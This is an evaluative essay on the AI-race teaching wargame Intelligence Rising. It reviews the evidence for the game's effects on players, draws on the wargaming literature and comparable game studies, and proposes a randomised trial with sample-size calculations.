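Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, but as research it comes closest to system exploration. It shows how people interested in AI think a race might unfold, and it can suggest dangers that deserve more study, such as the moment one side realises its rival is about to deploy RTAI. It has worked less well as an innovation game, because government players struggled to come up with inventive regulation.

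Running games under alternative conditions would be the most useful next step, because it could separate the effects of the rules from the players' choices. Facilitators could, for example, run the same scenario with slower AI progress, without telling players when the game will end, or without individual victory conditions. If teams still refused to delay RTAI, the finding would be much stronger. The comparison would take many games with similar groups of players, and preferably facilitators who didn't know what result to expect.

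## Does a session change what players think or do?

Intelligence Rising could be worth running for its effect on the players, even if its games have no predictive value. The table below distinguishes four possible effects, using the example of an imagined civil servant who works on AI security.

| Effect | What it might look like | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | She recommends the game to a colleague | A feedback form |
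| Knowledge or beliefs | She now thinks the theft of AI models is a serious problem | The same questions before and after, put to players and to similar people who didn't play |
| Behaviour at work | She asks for a security review of a company her department funds | A record of what players and similar non-players did over the following months |
| Policy | Her government makes such reviews compulsory | Documents and interviews showing who proposed the rule, why, and whether it was coming anyway |

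Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. Policy effects are also likely to be rare. If one player in two hundred changed an important law, that could justify the whole programme, but it would not show up in a survey average.

### What the organisers report

Avin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that satisfaction with the early games "appears high". Most players were interested in playing again, and many wanted to read more about the organisations and strategic questions involved. The paper gives no figures. Other wargames get similar reactions. Rosen and Kerr (2024), in *Wargaming Preferences*, found that students at the US Naval War College saw a naval wargame as a valuable way to learn, but this doesn't measure what the students learned.

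Gruetzemacher and colleagues make stronger claims. They report that players' beliefs can change a lot, which wasn't obvious to the researchers when they started. Playing made it normal to talk about transformative AI, a subject that can seem too speculative or controversial at work. Players often arrived fairly confident about how AI would develop and left more aware of the uncertainty. They also became humbler about strategic plans after seeing teams with other goals thwart theirs. Acting as a rival gave them some insight into that rival's motives and constraints, and they came to appreciate how much cybersecurity and computing power matter.

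The paper calls these "facilitator impressions", formed in conversations with players during and immediately after games. It doesn't report how many players changed their minds or whether the changes lasted.

Some of the impressions are easier to accept than others. A facilitator can hear whether people are talking more freely about transformative AI during a session, but will have a much harder time telling whether a player understands the Chinese government better after playing its role for an afternoon.

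The facilitators also noticed that players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first couple of turns, and about catastrophic risks later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues take this shift as a sign that the game broadens people's perspectives. But the technology tree introduces more dangerous systems in later turns, so players would probably talk about catastrophe by the end even if nobody had changed their mind about the real world.

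However, players often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators thought this might be a realistic judgement about markets or a failure of imagination, and cited the East India Company as a precedent for such a company.

CSER says one of the game's aims is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible". By that standard, a session succeeds with a player who comes to expect such AI sooner, whether or not the new belief is accurate, so a good evaluation would also need to check accuracy.

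### The promised impact study

The organisers have collected better evidence than they have published. CSER's undated page describes surveys before and after sessions, observation during play and assessments by the facilitator, and says a series of academic publications will follow "shortly". In June 2024 the trustees of Technology Strategy Roleplay wrote that they had yet to formally publish what they had learned from impact evaluations going back to 2019. They were preparing a paper on how well the game communicates catastrophic risks from AI and how it affects players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. They also planned to bring in outside evaluation experts.

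Gruetzemacher and colleagues again wrote in their 2025 paper that a study using surveys and interviews was under way. The study does not appear to have been published as of December 2026.

The charity is small and academic publishing is slow, which may explain the delay. But outsiders can't credit the game with results they haven't seen. Even a simple table of players' answers before and after a session, with the number who didn't respond, would be more informative than the impressions published so far.

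No player seems to have publicly traced a policy, a hire or a company decision to a session either. The clearest visible result is the set of instructions from the Netherlands, which spreads the game but doesn't change how anyone builds or governs AI. Officials often can't discuss how they reached a decision, so their silence is only weak evidence that the sessions had no effect.

### What players took from one game

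Several players have described the same online game in public. Their accounts are anecdotes, but they show how differently people can interpret one session.

The teams had agreed to stop most research that would make AI more capable and concentrate on safety. When China built a large lead in cyber power, the US team agreed to ignore Alphabet's work on cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and openly pursued AGI. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons. China still won, by deploying a safe system and using it to impose communist rule on the world.

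A player on the US team was unnerved by how easily they had given up on cooperation for a slim chance of winning. The agreement collapsed in about ten minutes, and for two of those minutes the player couldn't think of a response. The player wrote that they had never had a "visceral appreciation" of how such mistakes could happen until they played.

The player running China drew the more cynical lesson that political actors who hide their intentions, make token gestures of goodwill and build up power in secret can outmaneuver actors who are open about their good intentions. This player had left out a promise not to hack when redrafting the agreement, and the US player signed the new version in a hurry without noticing.

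Both lessons fit what happened. An organiser who hopes to teach cooperation would want to know how many players draw the second. Confusion about the rules also contributed to the collapse, because the Alphabet player had wanted to keep the research secret but hadn't understood how secret actions worked.

### Why a game can persuade people, and mislead them

Wargamers have an explanation for reactions like the US player's. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) argue that a game gives players a "synthetic experience", closer to living through an event than to reading about it. Players have to make decisions, defend them in front of other people and deal with the consequences. They also create much of the story, so it feels like their own. Their emotions can outlast their belief in the scenario.

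The psychological explanation for this is less well supported than the description. Perla and McGrady suggest that people briefly believe a story and then sort fact from fiction. They cite an experiment in which students read either a plain account of how George Washington became president or one that made the result seem uncertain. The second group took longer to confirm that he had been the first president. Perla and McGrady admit that this "doesn't prove much", and the students were reading, not playing a game.

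Their argument also has a gap. They say that readers check a story less carefully when they don't need to act on it, but that players suspend disbelief more fully because they do have to act. Both could be true if acting in a game differs from acting in the real world, but the experiment doesn't test that.

Their best-known example of influence on policy is President Clinton's interest in biological terrorism. Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about a biological attack, and was so alarmed that he asked intelligence experts how credible it was. The White House ran a wargame on the subject in March 1998. A special cabinet meeting followed on 10 April, and Clinton then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism.

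Intelligence Rising's organisers hope for this kind of result, but it isn't clear how much the wargame contributed. Clinton was already worried because of the novel, and Perla and McGrady themselves say the game reinforced that worry.

They also warn that the same power can teach people something false. In June 2001, senior officials and former governors played Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack, with former senator Sam Nunn as the president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which made the outbreak almost impossible to stop. Nunn later told Congress about the players' "shock, stress, and horror" and said the game had convinced him that public health was a national security issue. Critics accused the designers of greatly overstating the danger, and Perla and McGrady agree that the transmission rate was wrong. Other exercises then applied some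 of Dark Winter's assumptions to different diseases.

Nunn's conclusion about public health may still have been right. But a frightening game can be just as persuasive when its numbers are wrong, and players can rarely check them.

Some of Intelligence Rising's assumptions, such as its fast timeline, could mislead players, and nobody has published evidence that the warning in the debrief works. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on powerful actors and gave little room to marginalised groups or to forces that no single actor controls, so a player could easily leave thinking that four organisations will decide everything.

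Perla and McGrady call wargaming's record uneven. They credit US Navy games in the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the Pacific war. But a 2004 game run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency didn't seem to help the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina. They also cite the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who thought people learn to handle complex problems by facing one situation after another and discussing their mistakes, but most Intelligence Rising players get only one afternoon.

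### What studies of other games have measured

There seem to be no published before-and-after results from other AI policy exercises with officials in 2025 or 2026. The closest comparison is a role-playing game about climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly. Researchers ran it with 84 people in 2018 and 2019, partly alongside United Nations climate talks. They had hoped to reach diplomats, but only 8% of the participants were diplomats, and most of the others were scientists or worked for NGOs. Half of the participants completed surveys before and after the game.

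Average concern about tipping points rose from 4.46 to 4.62 on a five-point scale, a change small enough to be due to chance. There was little room for it to rise, because 85% of the respondents were already very concerned. In the debriefs, however, most of those who spoke said the game had made them more concerned. The researchers suspect that their survey missed some real changes, partly because the people who spoke weren't always the people who filled in both forms. But the gap between the survey and the debriefs is a reason for caution about the published claims for Intelligence Rising, which are based on conversations with players.

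The climate game had clearer effects on specific beliefs, and not all of them were intended. The share of respondents who thought it virtually certain that coral reefs would pass their tipping point rose from 13% to 53%. Both the introductory talk and the game treated this as a fact from the start, so the talk alone might have changed their minds. Respondents also came to think the loss of Arctic summer sea ice was less likely. The researchers attribute this to the computer's dice, which triggered the loss in only three of the workshops. If they are right, players drew conclusions from chance events in their own session, which is a serious concern for Intelligence Rising because it ends with a dice roll on the fate of the world.

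The best evidence that a game can change behaviour comes from rural India. In *Games create lasting impact*, Steimanis describes a field experiment in which 784 people from 56 randomly selected communities played games about managing a shared local resource. Two years later, their communities were managing water more sustainably than 27 comparison communities. The effect was more likely where more women had played.

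These players had a big advantage over most officials because they shared a dam with their neighbours, played a game about the same kind of problem, and could then act on what they had learned together. A civil servant who plays Intelligence Rising at a conference goes back to colleagues who weren't there. The Indian result therefore supports running sessions with whole teams that make decisions together more than it supports inviting one person from each department.

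### How to test Intelligence Rising

A useful trial is possible even with small groups of busy officials. The organisers could recruit people willing to give up an afternoon and randomly assign them to the game or to a briefing of equal length on the same material. The comparison group needs a briefing because four hours of almost any good teaching about AI should change some answers. People in that group could play the game after the trial, which would make recruitment easier.

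Both groups would answer the same questions beforehand, just afterwards and six months later. Some questions should have correct answers, such as what computing power AI companies need. To test for humility, the organisers could ask for a range of dates for some AI advance and check whether it widens. They should also ask about things the game simplifies or exaggerates. If players move towards the game's assumptions and the briefing group doesn't, the debrief isn't correcting those distortions.

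Twenty sessions with 8 players each would give 160 players. But people in the same session hear the same arguments and see the same ending, so their answers will tend to be alike. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of players per session. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar answers are within a session. It is 0 if players' answers are no more alike within a session than between sessions, and 1 if everyone in a session gives the same answer. Dividing the number of players by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide as much information.

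Nobody has published an intraclass correlation (ICC) for Intelligence Rising. If it were 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, and the 160 players would provide about as much information as 94 independent players.

| Assumed ICC | Design effect | Effective number of players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 160 |
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 119 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 94 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 67 |

Larger sessions would increase the loss. With the same ICC of 0.1, eight sessions of 20 players would also reach 160 people, but they would provide only as much information as about 55 independent players.

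If the briefing group is the same size and its answers are equally clustered, each group would have an effective sample size of 94. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold. That is 0.4 points on a five-point scale if answers have a standard deviation of one point. Concern rose by only 0.16 points after the climate game, so this trial would probably miss an effect of that size. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would make smaller effects easier to detect, but if only four people from each session replied after six months, the effective sample size would fall to about 62 in each group.

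The charity recorded about twenty sessions in its first 18 months, so running that many for the trial would be a big commitment but not an unrealistic one.

Changes in what participants do at work need to be measured differently. Before the session, each participant could list two or three decisions they expect to face in the next six months, such as whether to fund a security project or how to respond to a consultation. Afterwards, an interviewer who doesn't know which group each participant was in could interview them and look at any documents they can share. For the few who report a major policy change, the evaluator should also ask colleagues when the idea first came up. A memo proposing the change before the session would be good evidence that the game didn't cause it.
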